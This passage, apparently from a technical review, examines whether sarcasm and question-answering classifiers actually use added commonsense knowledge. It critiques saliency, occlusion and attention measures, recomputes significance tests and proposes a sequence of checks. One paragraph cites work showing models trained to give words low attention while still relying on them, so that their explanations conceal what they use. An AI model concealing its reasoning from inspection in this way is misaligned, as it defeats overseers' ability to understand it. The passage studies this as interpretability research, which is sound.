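The occlusion test is more informative. It set either the message vector or both COMET vectors to zero and measured the average absolute change in the classifier's confidence. Removing the message changed confidence by 27.99%, and removing the COMET knowledge changed it by 1.38%. For comparison, if a classifier's confidence averaged 78% and removing the message left it at 50%, the change would be 28 points.

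Because these are absolute changes, the 1.38% is good evidence of low average reliance. But the paper doesn't report the direction of the changes, the flip rate, or which dataset or edge arrangement the test used.

### Message information in the knowledge nodes

Another experiment removed the message's node after the graph network had run, so that the final layers received only the two COMET nodes. Accuracy was 67.27% with edges in both directions and 67.36% with edges from message to knowledge, but 55.00% with edges from knowledge to message.

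The difference arises because, in the first two arrangements, the graph network passes information from the message into the COMET nodes before the message's own node disappears. In the third, they receive no information, so the classifier can achieve 55% from the COMET lines alone, compared with 50% for guessing.

The COMET nodes can therefore carry nearly everything the classifier uses from the message. If saliency is measured after the graph network, a high score for a COMET node may reflect the message information inside it. The score can also understate the effect of the knowledge, because setting the COMET nodes to zero doesn't remove knowledge that has already passed into the message's node.

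Measuring saliency before the graph network avoids both problems. The tests probably measured it there, because the saliency map has 768 features per vector, the same as DistilBERT's output, although the paper doesn't say so explicitly. A classifier that concatenates text and knowledge needs the same precaution, because its token vectors mix from the first layer onwards.

### Did the knowledge hurt sincere messages?

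To find out where the knowledge did harm, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi looked at the test messages that the baseline classified correctly and the model with knowledge got wrong. Call this set $S$. Their measure, *non-sarcastic class coverage*, is the share of these messages that were sincere:

$$C^{NS} = \frac{|\{x \in S : x \text{ is sincere}\}|}{|S|}$$

It was 83.8% on headlines, 64.6% on SemEval and 96.8% on Reddit. After reading some of the sincere messages, the researchers concluded that COMET's lines fail to explain them and act as irrelevant context that lowers performance. In one tweet, for example, someone wondered whether something was available as an audio book. COMET's lines were that the person wants to be entertained and learns something new, which doesn't help to classify the tweet.

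The size of $S$ isn't in the paper, but we can estimate it. The two models gave the same label to 91.6% of the 958 SemEval test tweets, so they disagreed on about 80. Since there are only two labels, exactly one model was right on each of those. The version with edges in both directions had the largest loss, 1.21 points, or about 12 tweets. With a difference of 12, only the baseline was right on about 46 of the 80 tweets, and only the model with knowledge was right on about 34.

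*McNemar's test* shows whether such a difference could easily be chance. If the models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. With $b = 46$ and $c = 34$, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{12^2}{80} = 1.8$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18. A difference at least this large would turn up in 18% of such comparisons even if the knowledge had no effect on accuracy.

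This calculation understates the evidence because it treats the 1.21-point loss, an average over five splits, as if it came from one. Five independent test sets with these same counts would give a statistic of 9 and a p-value of about 0.003. But the random splits reuse many of the same tweets, so the evidence is weaker than that. The calculation also uses the largest of the three losses. For the smallest, 0.43 points, the counts would be about 42 and 38 and the statistic only 0.2. On Reddit, the estimated counts are 34 and 30, a difference well within chance.

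More basically, the coverage figures describe only the messages that the baseline got right and the new model got wrong. Suppose the new model is just more likely to answer "sarcastic", so that every disagreement is a message the baseline labeled sincere and the new model labels sarcastic. The new model then gets the sincere messages wrong and the sarcastic ones right, so coverage is 100% whatever the content of the knowledge. The 96.8% on Reddit, about 33 of 34 messages, is close to this pattern.

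Testing for such a shift requires knowing how many of the roughly 30 Reddit messages that only the new model got right were sarcastic, which the paper doesn't report. If nearly all of them were, a moved threshold would explain the result. High coverage also isn't evidence of harm, since it was 83.8% on the headlines, where accuracy didn't fall.

The experiment also didn't compare two training runs of the baseline. Two copies of DistilBERT trained with different seeds would disagree on some tweets too, and one might predict "sarcastic" more often by chance. Without that comparison, we can't attribute the 80 disagreements to COMET.

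The explanation is also incomplete. If a contrast between what someone wants and what happens to them suggests sarcasm, its absence should suggest sincerity. COMET's lines would therefore be useful for both kinds of message if they revealed such contrasts reliably, but the published examples suggest that they don't. For a sarcastic tweet about watching a film about murder at Christmas, COMET's lines described the person as wanting to have fun and getting tired, which is no more revealing than the lines about the audio book.

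### Sarcasm with a polarity contrast

SemEval also sorts its ironic tweets into types, including *polarity contrast*, where the literal sentiment is the opposite of the intended one. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi kept only the sincere tweets and those with a polarity contrast, coverage fell from 64.6% to 57.1%. They inferred that commonsense knowledge helps only with this type of sarcasm.

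Coverage can't support that inference. Lower coverage means that a larger share of the lost tweets was sarcastic, and in this subset those all had a polarity contrast, the type that the knowledge was supposed to help with. Removing sarcastic tweets from $S$ while keeping all the sincere ones could only raise coverage, so the 57.1% must come from a new split or newly trained models, not from filtering the original predictions. With around 46 tweets in $S$, the standard error of each percentage is about 7 points, so a difference of 7.5 points could easily be chance.

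### How barely used knowledge could still do harm

Added knowledge can lower a classifier's accuracy even if the classifier relies on it little, though the evidence for harm is weak in this case. An average change of 1.38 points in confidence can include much larger changes for a few messages. For example, if 5% of messages moved by 20 points and the rest by 0.4, the average would be 1.38. In a test set of 958, that 5% is 48 messages, and any that started close enough to the boundary would change label. The loss on SemEval was only about 12 messages.

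If the effect was spread more evenly, fewer labels would change. About 1.38% of labels, or 13 of 958, would change if the predicted probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the size of each change didn't depend on the starting probability. That is far below the 80 disagreements between the two models, which suggests that most of those disagreements came from differences in training.

Differences in training can also lower accuracy without showing up in an occlusion test. Occlusion tests one trained network with and without the COMET vectors, whereas the accuracy table compares two networks trained separately. If chance correlations with COMET's lines led the second network to learn worse weights for the message, setting the COMET vectors to zero afterwards wouldn't repair those weights. The graph network's additional parameters could also have caused some overfitting, regardless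 of what the lines contained. Raman and colleagues found the same kind of gap in the opposite direction when a question-answering system kept most of its advantage over BERT after they replaced its graph vector with zeros.

A simple check would be to set the COMET vectors to zero in the trained network and measure its accuracy. If accuracy returned to about 69%, that would show that the knowledge lowers accuracy at prediction time. If it stayed near 68%, the cause would more likely be training or the architecture.

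### Later classifiers that use COMET

Other researchers have reported gains from the same source of knowledge. *Sarcasm Detection with Commonsense Knowledge* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) introduced SarDeCK, which combines BERT with COMET's output, and compared ways of selecting what to use from that output. *Commonsense Knowledge Enhanced Sentiment Dependency Graph for Sarcasm Detection* (Yu, Jin and colleagues) built on that work with CSDGCN. For each neutral word, COMET generates five possible effects, and CSDGCN keeps some of them based on their sentiment. For a traffic jam, for example, it adds "nervous" and "irritate", which conflict with a claim to be happy about the jam.

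CSDGCN puts these additions into two graphs, one of sentiment differences between words and one of grammatical relations. The table gives accuracy on three sets of tweets, named after the researchers who collected them. ADGCN is an earlier system that uses similar graphs and a sentiment dictionary, but not COMET.

| Classifier | Riloff | Ptáček | Ghosh |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.72% | 78.64% | 79.23% |
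| ADGCN | 83.10% | 82.12% | 82.90% |
| SarDeCK | 81.75% | 84.74% | 83.91% |
| CSDGCN | 87.16% | 84.95% | 85.93% |
| CSDGCN without COMET in the sentiment graph | 78.37% | 77.79% | 78.29% |

Removing COMET's words from the sentiment graph lowered CSDGCN's score by 7 to 9 points, leaving it less accurate than ADGCN and even plain BERT. Those two systems never had COMET's knowledge, so losing it can't fully explain the drop. CSDGCN may also work badly when one of its expected inputs is missing, which makes the drop weaker evidence that the knowledge matters than its size suggests. A swap test would have avoided this problem.

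The comparisons between systems are also shaky. The Riloff test set has only 148 tweets, so CSDGCN's lead over ADGCN there is six tweets. The table shows CSDGCN's scores with whichever selection rule did best on each dataset. With the worst rule, CSDGCN scored below SarDeCK on two of the three datasets. For BERT on the Ptáček tweets, Yu and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 79.50, a precision of 76.36 and a recall of 70.04. At least one of these figures is wrong, because macro-F1 can't exceed the average of macro-precision and macro-recall, which is 73.2.

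Min, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Just Like a Human Would, Direct Access to Sarcasm*, append COMET's output to the message, using "then may" to introduce a likely result and "and I feel" to introduce a likely emotion. But COMET tends to interpret sarcasm literally. For a tweet that called a weekend of work the most exciting thing to look forward to, it predicted a promotion and happiness. Their system, SD-APRR, therefore learns a mask that can reduce the weight of any word, and in this example the mask gave "happy" a low weight.

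SD-APRR scored 72.2% on SemEval, compared with 71.7% for SarDeCK. Removing the likely result raised SD-APRR's accuracy to 72.7% but lowered its macro-F1 from 70.7 to 70.0. Removing the emotion lowered accuracy to 70.9%. On three other datasets, removing either part lowered scores by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Half a point on SemEval is four tweets, so some of these differences mean little. Min and colleagues never removed both parts together, so the experiment doesn't measure the total contribution of the knowledge. The mask helped on three datasets, but accuracy on the largest dataset was 0.4 points higher without it.

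### Knowledge from search engines and larger models

*Detecting Emotional Incongruity of Sarcasm by Commonsense Reasoning* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) replaced COMET with passages from Bing search and background that GPT-4o wrote from those passages. Its system, EICR, then looks for contradictions in a graph of the message and the background. EICR scored 80.1% on SemEval, compared with 70.2% for RoBERTa.

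The EICR paper reports a large loss from removing the background, but little effect from changing the model that wrote it. With BLOOM 3B, a far weaker model than GPT-4o, accuracy was still 78.5% on SemEval and fell by 1.0 to 1.9 points on the other four datasets. One explanation is that the Bing passages contained most of the useful facts. Another is that most of EICR's advantage comes from its other components, which include a separate RoBERTa model trained to recognise contradictions. Testing with mismatched background would help to distinguish these explanations, but the experiments didn't include it.

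In *Think Twice Before You Judge*, Jana, Kundu and Singh (2025) used explanations written by the multimodal model Qwen2-VL-7B to help classify posts that combine text with an image. Their classifier, MiDRE, has one part that reads only the post and another that also reads the explanations. A learned gate sets the weight of each part. On 2,409 test posts, accuracy was 86.18% with the gate and 84.84% when the two outputs were added instead.

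They also published the counts missing from the COMET experiment. With only one part at a time, the version with explanations scored 84.06% and the version without scored 82.27%. Only the version with explanations was right on 154 posts, and only the version without them was right on 111. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 7.0 and a p-value of about 0.008, so the advantage is unlikely to come from the choice of test posts, although a second training run could still change it. The 111 posts show how many correct answers a classifier can lose while improving overall.

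As with KASD, some of the gain may come from a second model's judgement, because the prompt asked Qwen2-VL to decide whether the post was sarcastic and then explain why. Jana and colleagues argue that even noisy explanations provide useful cues, but they support this with two examples they chose. Replacing each post's explanation with one from another post would have been a better test.

The kind of knowledge can also matter. In *Towards Multi-Modal Sarcasm Detection via Hierarchical Congruity Modeling with Knowledge Enhancement*, Liu, Wang and Li (2022) compared three ways of describing a post's image. Full captions improved results, while lists of attributes and adjective-noun pairs lowered them. The researchers had expected the lists to be noisier because the programs that produce them choose from a fixed set of terms that often fits the image badly.

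### Prompted sarcasm detectors

Language models prompted to classify sarcasm can also benefit from background knowledge. Iskandardinata, Christian and Suhartono (2025), in *Context-Aware Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting for Sarcasm Detection*, started with a prompt that makes the model analyse what a message implies and then reconsider its analysis. Adding web search results about unfamiliar words improved macro-F1 by 9.87% on Indonesian tweets, which contain regional slang and cultural references. On two English datasets, they instead had the model write down what it already knew about the names in the message, which improved macro-F1 by 3.29% and 4.08%. This background came from the model, so the gains must come from making its existing knowledge easier to use or from the extra text itself.

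*RAM-SD* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divided the task among several copies of GPT-4o, one of which supplies facts about people and events. Removing that copy lowered average macro-F1 by 2.43 points, from 77.74 to 75.31. Removing the copy that looks for rhetorical devices lowered it by a similar amount, 2.57 points, so factual knowledge doesn't seem especially important to the system.

RAM-SD also retrieves three sarcastic and three sincere examples for each message. On SemEval, 97.4% of its errors were sincere tweets that it labelled sarcastic. In one error that Zhou and colleagues traced, the retrieved examples resembled the tweet mainly because they also mentioned other users, but the planning step treated the resemblance as a sign of "indirect mockery". The later steps built on that reading, and the system chose the wrong label with 85% confidence. On two other datasets, most errors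 were sarcastic messages labelled sincere, so added material doesn't always push a model towards "sarcastic". The error counts cover only the complete system, so they don't show whether GPT-4o would have had the same bias on SemEval without the retrieved examples.

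## What a saliency score cannot show, and the tests that fill the gap

The low saliency scores in the sarcasm experiment are evidence that the classifier made little use of COMET only if the saliency method is *faithful*, meaning that its scores reflect what the model used to reach its prediction. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) notes that an explanation can be convincing without being faithful, and vice versa.

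Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody knows in advance which parts of the input a trained network uses. A common check removes the parts of the input that a method ranks highest and measures how far the network's output falls, but this favours methods that also work by removal. Trinh and colleagues found that two such checks ranked four attribution methods similarly. On two of their three models, the ranking changed when they used a measure that took correct answers into account.

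### Planting a clue

Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by planting clues in sentiment and toxicity datasets. In the simplest version, one artificial token marks the first label and another marks the second. In a harder version, these tokens count only if a third token is also present. In another, the label depends on the order of two tokens. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of training examples, inserting the tokens at random positions and labeling each copy by the rule, regardless of what the text said.

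Two checks confirm that the model uses the planted tokens. BERT trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% right on test sets where every example followed the rule, while BERT trained on the original data got 50%. The rest of the text therefore couldn't have supplied the labels, so a faithful method should rank the planted tokens first. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method placed at the top of its ranking for BERT, as a range over three datasets. LIME, the only method here that doesn't use gradients, fits a linear model to the predictions for thousands of copies of the text with random tokens blanked out.

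| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Gradient, average of components | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |

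The L2 norm was clearly the best method on BERT, but not on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence. On the LSTM, it found only about half the tokens in the two-token versions, while gradient-times-input was perfect on single tokens and scored 0.35 to 0.92 on the others. Each result comes from one training run, and the best method for one network may be a poor choice for another.

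Gradient-times-input may have done badly on BERT because of LayerNorm. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave exactly the same precision as gradient-times-input in all nine tests. We would expect this if the path from zero started before BERT's first LayerNorm, because LayerNorm cancels changes of scale and would make every point on the path nearly the same input.

The same protocol can test saliency for background knowledge. One could add one of two meaningless sentences to the background knowledge, such as "This entry is filed under aster" or "This entry is filed under birch", and let the choice of sentence determine the label in the extra examples. After the two accuracy checks, a faithful method should score the background knowledge above the message and pick out the planted sentence from any other background sentences.

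A more realistic version would put one marker in the message and another in the knowledge, and make the label depend on whether they match. Useful background should work like this, by changing how the classifier interprets a particular message. The test would also identify designs that can't use background this way. WS-BERT-Dual, for example, adds a score from the tweet to a score from the summary, so it can't represent a matching rule and would fail the accuracy check.

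A planted sentence that fully determines the label is a far stronger clue than most real background. A saliency method that finds the planted sentence could still miss weak reliance on real background, so passing this test is a minimum requirement.

### Removal creates an unfamiliar input

Suppose a classifier always received two background sentences in training. Setting the sentences to zero lowers its margin on one message from 1.2 to 0.2. In a copy trained with another seed, the same change raises the margin from 1.2 to 2.1. Neither network was trained on inputs containing a run of zeros, so we may learn little about the sentences from these scores.

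*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simpler case. Suppose BERT learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and we measure each word's importance by replacing it with the mask token. Every replacement produces the same input, a lone mask token, and the training data did not determine the model's output for it. Hase and colleagues accept that the measured change in output is real, but object that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, when it partly reflects the random starting weights.

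Across ten training seeds for each of two encoders, removing the same words in different ways gave very different accuracy. On film reviews, BERT was up to 10.45 points less accurate when zero vectors replaced the words than when mask tokens did. Using mask tokens or hiding the words from attention reduced accuracy the least.

The sarcasm experiment also used zero vectors, but its finding of low reliance is probably still correct, because an unfamiliar input is more likely to have made the 1.38% average change in confidence too large than too small.

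Hase and colleagues address this problem by training the classifier on inputs with missing tokens. Each training batch includes a second copy of every example, with the same label but 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. It improved accuracy on inputs with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods.

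For background knowledge, the equivalent is to train on each message both with and without its background. But this produces a different classifier, which may rely on the background less because it has learned to classify messages without it. For a classifier already in use, a swap is the better test.

### Two passages that state the same fact

Suppose two background sentences both say that the writer hates early mornings. The margin is 1.5 with both, 1.4 with either one alone and −0.3 with neither. Removing one at a time gives each sentence a score of 0.1, although removing both lowers the margin by 1.8.

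Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this effect in models that answer questions about long documents. They used facts that appeared more than once in the input, and hid either the passage that annotators had marked as the source or every known copy of the fact. The text-only model, Qwen3-4B, had answered 25 of these questions correctly. It still answered 76% of them correctly with the marked passage hidden, but only 20% with all the copies hidden. Across this model and three that read page images, 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct when the marked passage was hidden but not when every copy was. These percentages are based on only 25 to 32 questions per model, and the inputs always contained a copy, so they don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use.

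Yuan and colleagues distinguish between hiding one passage, which tests whether the model needs that passage, and hiding every copy of a fact, which tests whether the answer depends on that fact. Neither test shows which copy the model used.

More elaborate removal methods have the same problem. ContextCite, which fits a linear function to the effects of random removals, gave a passage with copies about a third of the score it gave a passage without them. The copies' scores added up to about the normal amount, so summing the scores of passages that state the same fact recovers most of the missing score. Trinh and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Qwen3-32B. The passage that one removal-based method ranked first out of six provided 86% of the accuracy gain from all six when used alone, but removing it eliminated only 25% of that gain.

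*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each passage by the information it adds once the model has all the others. This prevents repetition from inflating a passage's importance, but two exact duplicates each score zero, even if the answer depends on their content. In a small test with GPT-2 and overlapping passages, the method gave the same results as removing one passage at a time.

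Removing all the background at once solves the problem when copies of the same information are within it, but the message itself may contain another copy. The background then gets a low score because the classifier didn't need it, though the classifier may still have used it.

### Facts already stored in the weights

A classifier may also have learned the fact in pre-training. In the earlier example of the tweet about Republican presidents, a classifier that had learned that Donald Trump was a Republican president would give the same label without the background. Removing the background would then produce a score of zero whether or not the classifier used it. Changing "Republican" to "Democratic" in the background could distinguish the two cases, because the change can affect only a classifier that uses the background.

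Abbas, Zia and Windridge (*Cited but Unused*, 2026) did this with language models that answer questions from retrieved passages. They changed a number in the passages, often a date, and asked the question again. An answer with the new value must have come from the passages, and they attributed an answer with the old value to memory. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory.

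Qwen2.5-7B often knew a fact but did not use that knowledge to answer. It could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the answers, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. For such facts, deleting the original passages could leave the answer unchanged even though the model was using them.

Removal scores were therefore poor at telling whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. Abbas and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random answer from memory and a random answer from the passages in the right order, which is 0.5 by chance. Removing one passage at a time reached 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model, and ContextCite reached 0.51 on the one model they tested it with. Trinh and colleagues got a similar result when they used attribution scores to guess whether a passage's content was also in the model's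 weights. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Examining a model's hidden states helps only partly. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' hidden states with and without a document in the prompt. The differences separated documents the models had probably seen in pre-training from newer ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95. But although a model may be able to recall a document it has seen, this method can't show whether a particular answer came from memory.

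Editing the background is more informative than deleting it, but the edit has to be thorough. Abbas and colleagues first changed the passages but not their titles, so a passage about events in "2029" could still have the heading "2016 Summer Olympics". Models that copied the year from the heading appeared to be using memory, which roughly doubled the measured rates of memory use. In a stance dataset, a page title, a hashtag or the tweet itself could leak the original information in the same way.

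The false fact also has to be believable. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 4.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers seemed to come from memory, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. A model may read an absurd date and reject it, and this test counts that rejection as using memory.

### Attention weights as evidence of reliance

Attention weights may be a poor measure of reliance, though they are convenient because the network already computes them. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested them on LSTM networks with a single attention layer. If the weights showed importance, they should agree with gradients, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither held consistently. The weights' average rank correlation with gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47 on seven classification datasets. For one film review, Jain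 and Wallace found weights that moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction.

Correlations were much higher, at 0.65 to 0.81, in a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer. This suggests that part of the problem is the mixing of information between words. Once a word's vector contains information from its neighbours, the attention weight on that vector no longer measures attention to that word. BERT mixes vectors in every layer, so the same objection applies to its later attention weights.

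*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) shows more directly that low attention can't rule out reliance. It describes models, including BERT, that learned to give certain words low attention while still relying on them. Ordinary training doesn't reward a classifier for concealing which words it uses.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) gave the main reply in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argue that whether attention is an explanation depends on what counts as one, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model, not just swap its attention weights after training. They could train models to use very different weights, but those weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test, so they concluded that the earlier work hadn't disproved the usefulness of attention. *Learning to Deceive* also criticises the earlier test, pointing out that with so many possible weightings,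 some will naturally give the same prediction, and that the model never produces these weightings itself.

Other evidence falls between these positions. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Serrano and Smith found in 2019 that setting the highest attention weight to zero often left the prediction unchanged, but tokens with the highest weights generally mattered more than those with the lowest. They also found that combining each weight with its gradient ranked tokens by importance better than the weight alone did. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' AT2 predicted the effects of removing parts of the input well, but only after learning how much each attention head should count.

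The theory is also unsettled on whether attention explains predictions. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention are mistaken, and that the part of the attention matrix that affects the output does help explain predictions. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone should use attention to find out which input tokens mattered, when saliency methods exist for that purpose.

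Attention weights are more useful for measuring dilution by background knowledge than reliance on it, because they show how much of each head's attention the text has lost.

### A sequence of tests

Saliency works best as the last of five tests, because the others establish what its scores can mean.

1. Train the same encoder on the text alone, with at least five seeds. Comparing its accuracy with that of the classifier with knowledge gives the total effect of adding the knowledge, including any effect of extra parameters or longer inputs. Comparing two seeds of the baseline shows how many labels change by chance.

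2. Keep the trained classifier fixed and give each test message the knowledge that belongs to another. Record the changes in margin, the flip rate and the change in accuracy. This isolates reliance on the content. If all messages about a target share one summary, the replacement must come from a different target. Editing a single fact shows whether the classifier responds to that fact.

3. Train the classifier again with mismatched knowledge in both the training and test data. Comparing this version with the other two separates the usefulness of the content from the effect of everything else, as the random-text control did for INJECT.

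4. Plant knowledge sentences that determine the label and train once more. This shows whether the classifier can use its knowledge input at all. If it can't, finding no effect in the earlier tests says nothing about the real knowledge, which the program may, for example, have cut off at the length limit.

5. Compute saliency with a method that found the planted sentences. Its purpose is to locate the messages and sentences where the knowledge has the most influence, which the averages from the other tests can't do.

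With five seeds, the text-only, real and mismatched versions take 15 training runs, and the planted version adds at least one more. The swap in step 2 needs no training, so it is a good first test for an existing classifier.

"No change" in accuracy should mean no change larger than chance would produce. If two binary classifiers disagree on 80 test messages, one has to be right on at least 49 of them for McNemar's test to give a p-value below 0.05. A smaller lead is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it.

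The table combines three of the measurements. Saliency is the score for all the knowledge together, the swap effect is the change in margins in step 2, and accuracy is relative to the text-only baseline.

| Saliency | Swap effect | Accuracy | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | Higher | The classifier relies on the content. Step 3 shows how much of the gain comes from it. |
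| High | Large | No change | The classifier relies on the content, but it doesn't help overall. Check whether corrected and new errors cancel out. |
| High | Large | Lower | The classifier relies on the content, and this may be what hurts. Check which flips introduce errors. |
| High | Small | Higher | The particular content matters little. The gain probably comes from the architecture, the training or a moved threshold. |
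| High | Small | No change | The classifier responds to having something in the knowledge input, or removal has created an unfamiliar input. |
| High | Small | Lower | Length, format or dilution is a likelier cause than the content. |
| Low | Large | Any | The classifier reads the content, but saliency missed it. The message or the weights may already supply the same fact, or the gradient may be flat. |
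| Low | Small | Higher | The gain comes from training, the architecture or chance, not from facts consulted at prediction time. |
| Low | Small | No change | The classifier mostly ignores the knowledge, and there is no sign that it helped in training. |
| Low | Small | Lower | The loss probably arose in training or by chance. Removing the knowledge at prediction time is unlikely to repair it. |

The sarcasm classifier had low saliency and slightly lower accuracy on two of its three datasets. Without a swap test, it could belong in either the last row or the row for content that saliency missed. The swap test would give each message another message's COMET lines to determine which row is correct, and would require one more pass over the test set.

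## Using saliency to decide when knowledge should be used

Saliency scores can also serve as training targets to teach a model when to use its background knowledge. Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried this in *SALKG*, on multiple-choice questions with facts from the knowledge graph ConceptNet. Their system, SalKG, uses the correct answers in the training set to identify where the graph helped, then learns to predict where it will help on new questions.

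### How SalKG works

SalKG starts with two separately trained models. One sees only the question and a possible answer, and the other also receives a vector computed from the relevant part of the graph. Let $p_{\text{text}}$ and $p_{\text{graph}}$ be the probabilities they give to an answer. The *coarse* score rates the whole graph:

$$s_{\text{coarse}} = \begin{cases} p_{\text{graph}} - p_{\text{text}} & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ p_{\text{text}} - p_{\text{graph}} & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

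The score is positive when the graph model's probability is closer to the truth. Scores above 0.01 become a target $y = 1$ ("use the graph") and the rest become $y = 0$. A third network then learns to predict $y$ without seeing the correct answer. Its prediction $\hat{y}$, between 0 and 1, weights the outputs of the two models:

$$F = \hat{y}\,F_{\text{graph}} + (1-\hat{y})\,F_{\text{text}}$$

The training loss combines the ordinary loss on the answers with a loss on the predicted targets:

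$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{sal}}$$

Here $L_{\text{sal}}$ is the cross-entropy between $\hat{y}$ and $y$, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

The coarse score, which Chan and colleagues call saliency, is closer to a measure of usefulness than of reliance. Like the pointwise measure of usable information, it compares two trained models, so chance differences between training runs also affect it.

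The *fine* score rates single concepts or paths in the graph. If $\phi(u)$ is the gradient-times-input or occlusion score of item $u$, then

$$s_{\text{fine}}(u) = \begin{cases} \phi(u) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -\phi(u) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

SalKG labels the most salient 10% of items in each graph as useful and trains the graph model's attention weights to match these labels. A hybrid version adds a coarse predictor that determines how much to use the graph model.

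### Oracle results and real gains

To see how much good choices about using knowledge could improve accuracy, Chan and colleagues first gave the system targets computed from the test labels. For BERT with the graph network MHGRN on CommonsenseQA, the coarse oracle raised accuracy from 56.57% to 66.16%. With occlusion scores, the fine oracle reached 91.06% and the hybrid oracle 95.89%.

These upper bounds are very generous. Suppose the graph model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.40 and a wrong answer 0.45, while the text model gives them 0.25 and 0.35, so both models choose wrongly. The coarse oracle takes the correct answer's probability from the graph model (0.40) and the wrong answer's from the text model (0.35), so it chooses correctly. The fine oracle can leak even more information about the correct answer, because which concepts it keeps for an answer depends on whether that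 answer is correct.

Without test labels, the gains were much smaller. The table shows average accuracy over several training runs, so the baselines differ slightly from those in the oracle experiment. RN and PathGen are two other ways of encoding the graph.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, BERT and MHGRN | CommonsenseQA, RoBERTa and RN | OpenBookQA, RoBERTa and PathGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 53.13% | 69.65% | 68.73% |
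| Text and graph | 57.48% | 71.37% | 68.40% |
| Average of the two models | 56.14% | 71.15% | 69.67% |
| SalKG, coarse | 57.98% | 73.11% | 70.02% |
| SalKG, fine | 54.36% | 71.64% | 51.51% |
| SalKG, hybrid | 58.70% | 74.13% | 69.80% |

The largest improvement over the best of the first three rows was 2.76 points, for RoBERTa with RN. The best version of SalKG outscored the best alternative in all 11 combinations of dataset and model, but only two of the differences had a p-value below 0.05.

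One run with BERT and PathGen shows why the gap is so large. The text model and the graph model were both right on 46.01% of the questions, only the text model on 9.43%, and only the graph model on 10.64%. Choosing the right model every time would score 66.08%. Always choosing the graph model would score 56.65%, exactly what coarse SalKG scored in that run. To score two points higher, coarse SalKG would have had to choose correctly on about 63% of the questions that only one model got right. Always choosing the graph model is correct on 53% of them.

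Chan and colleagues think a better predictor could narrow the gap. But some of the gap may be impossible to close, because two text-only models trained with different seeds would also disagree, and an oracle choosing between them would also beat both. Running the oracle on two such models would show how much of the 66% comes from the graph.

Part of coarse SalKG's gain may also come from combining two models. With RoBERTa and MHGRN, shuffling the graph's concept names lowered the graph model's accuracy from 73.1% to 67.4%, but coarse SalKG's only from 73.6% to 71.8%. Falling back to the text model therefore protected coarse SalKG well. Yet it still scored 2.2 points above the text-only model, even though the facts no longer made sense.

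MiDRE, the sarcasm classifier with a learned gate, would have scored 88.7% given a perfect choice between its versions with and without explanations, about 2.5 points more than the gate achieved.

### Two versions that failed

Training the model on which facts to use, without first deciding whether to use any, usually made it worse. On OpenBookQA with PathGen, accuracy fell from 68.40% to 51.51%. Chan and colleagues think the model overfits because it has to attend to particular facts even when the graph doesn't help. This is likely because the training targets count the top 10% of a graph as useful even if every fact in it is harmful. Other cutoffs between 2% and 70% didn't solve the problem.

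The hybrid version's recovery to 69.80% fits this explanation, but it doesn't show that the fine targets became useful. The text model scored 68.73% alone, so the hybrid could have recovered just by relying on it.

The other failure came from measuring the graph's usefulness by occlusion. Chan and colleagues replaced the graph's vector with zeros and used the change in probability as the coarse score. On CommonsenseQA's development set, accuracy with BERT and MHGRN was 57.60% using these scores and 59.49% using scores from two separate models. With PathGen, the accuracies were 56.32% and 60.72%. Gradient-times-input did slightly worse than occlusion in both cases.

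Occlusion measures how much the graph model relies on its graph, but the decision to use the graph depends on whether a separate text-only model would do better. Chan and colleagues' explanation suggests that these versions also mixed the graph's vector with zeros instead of mixing the two models' predictions. If so, some of the loss came from falling back on zeros instead of the text-only model's predictions, rather than from worse saliency scores.

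### Saliency and human judgements of usefulness

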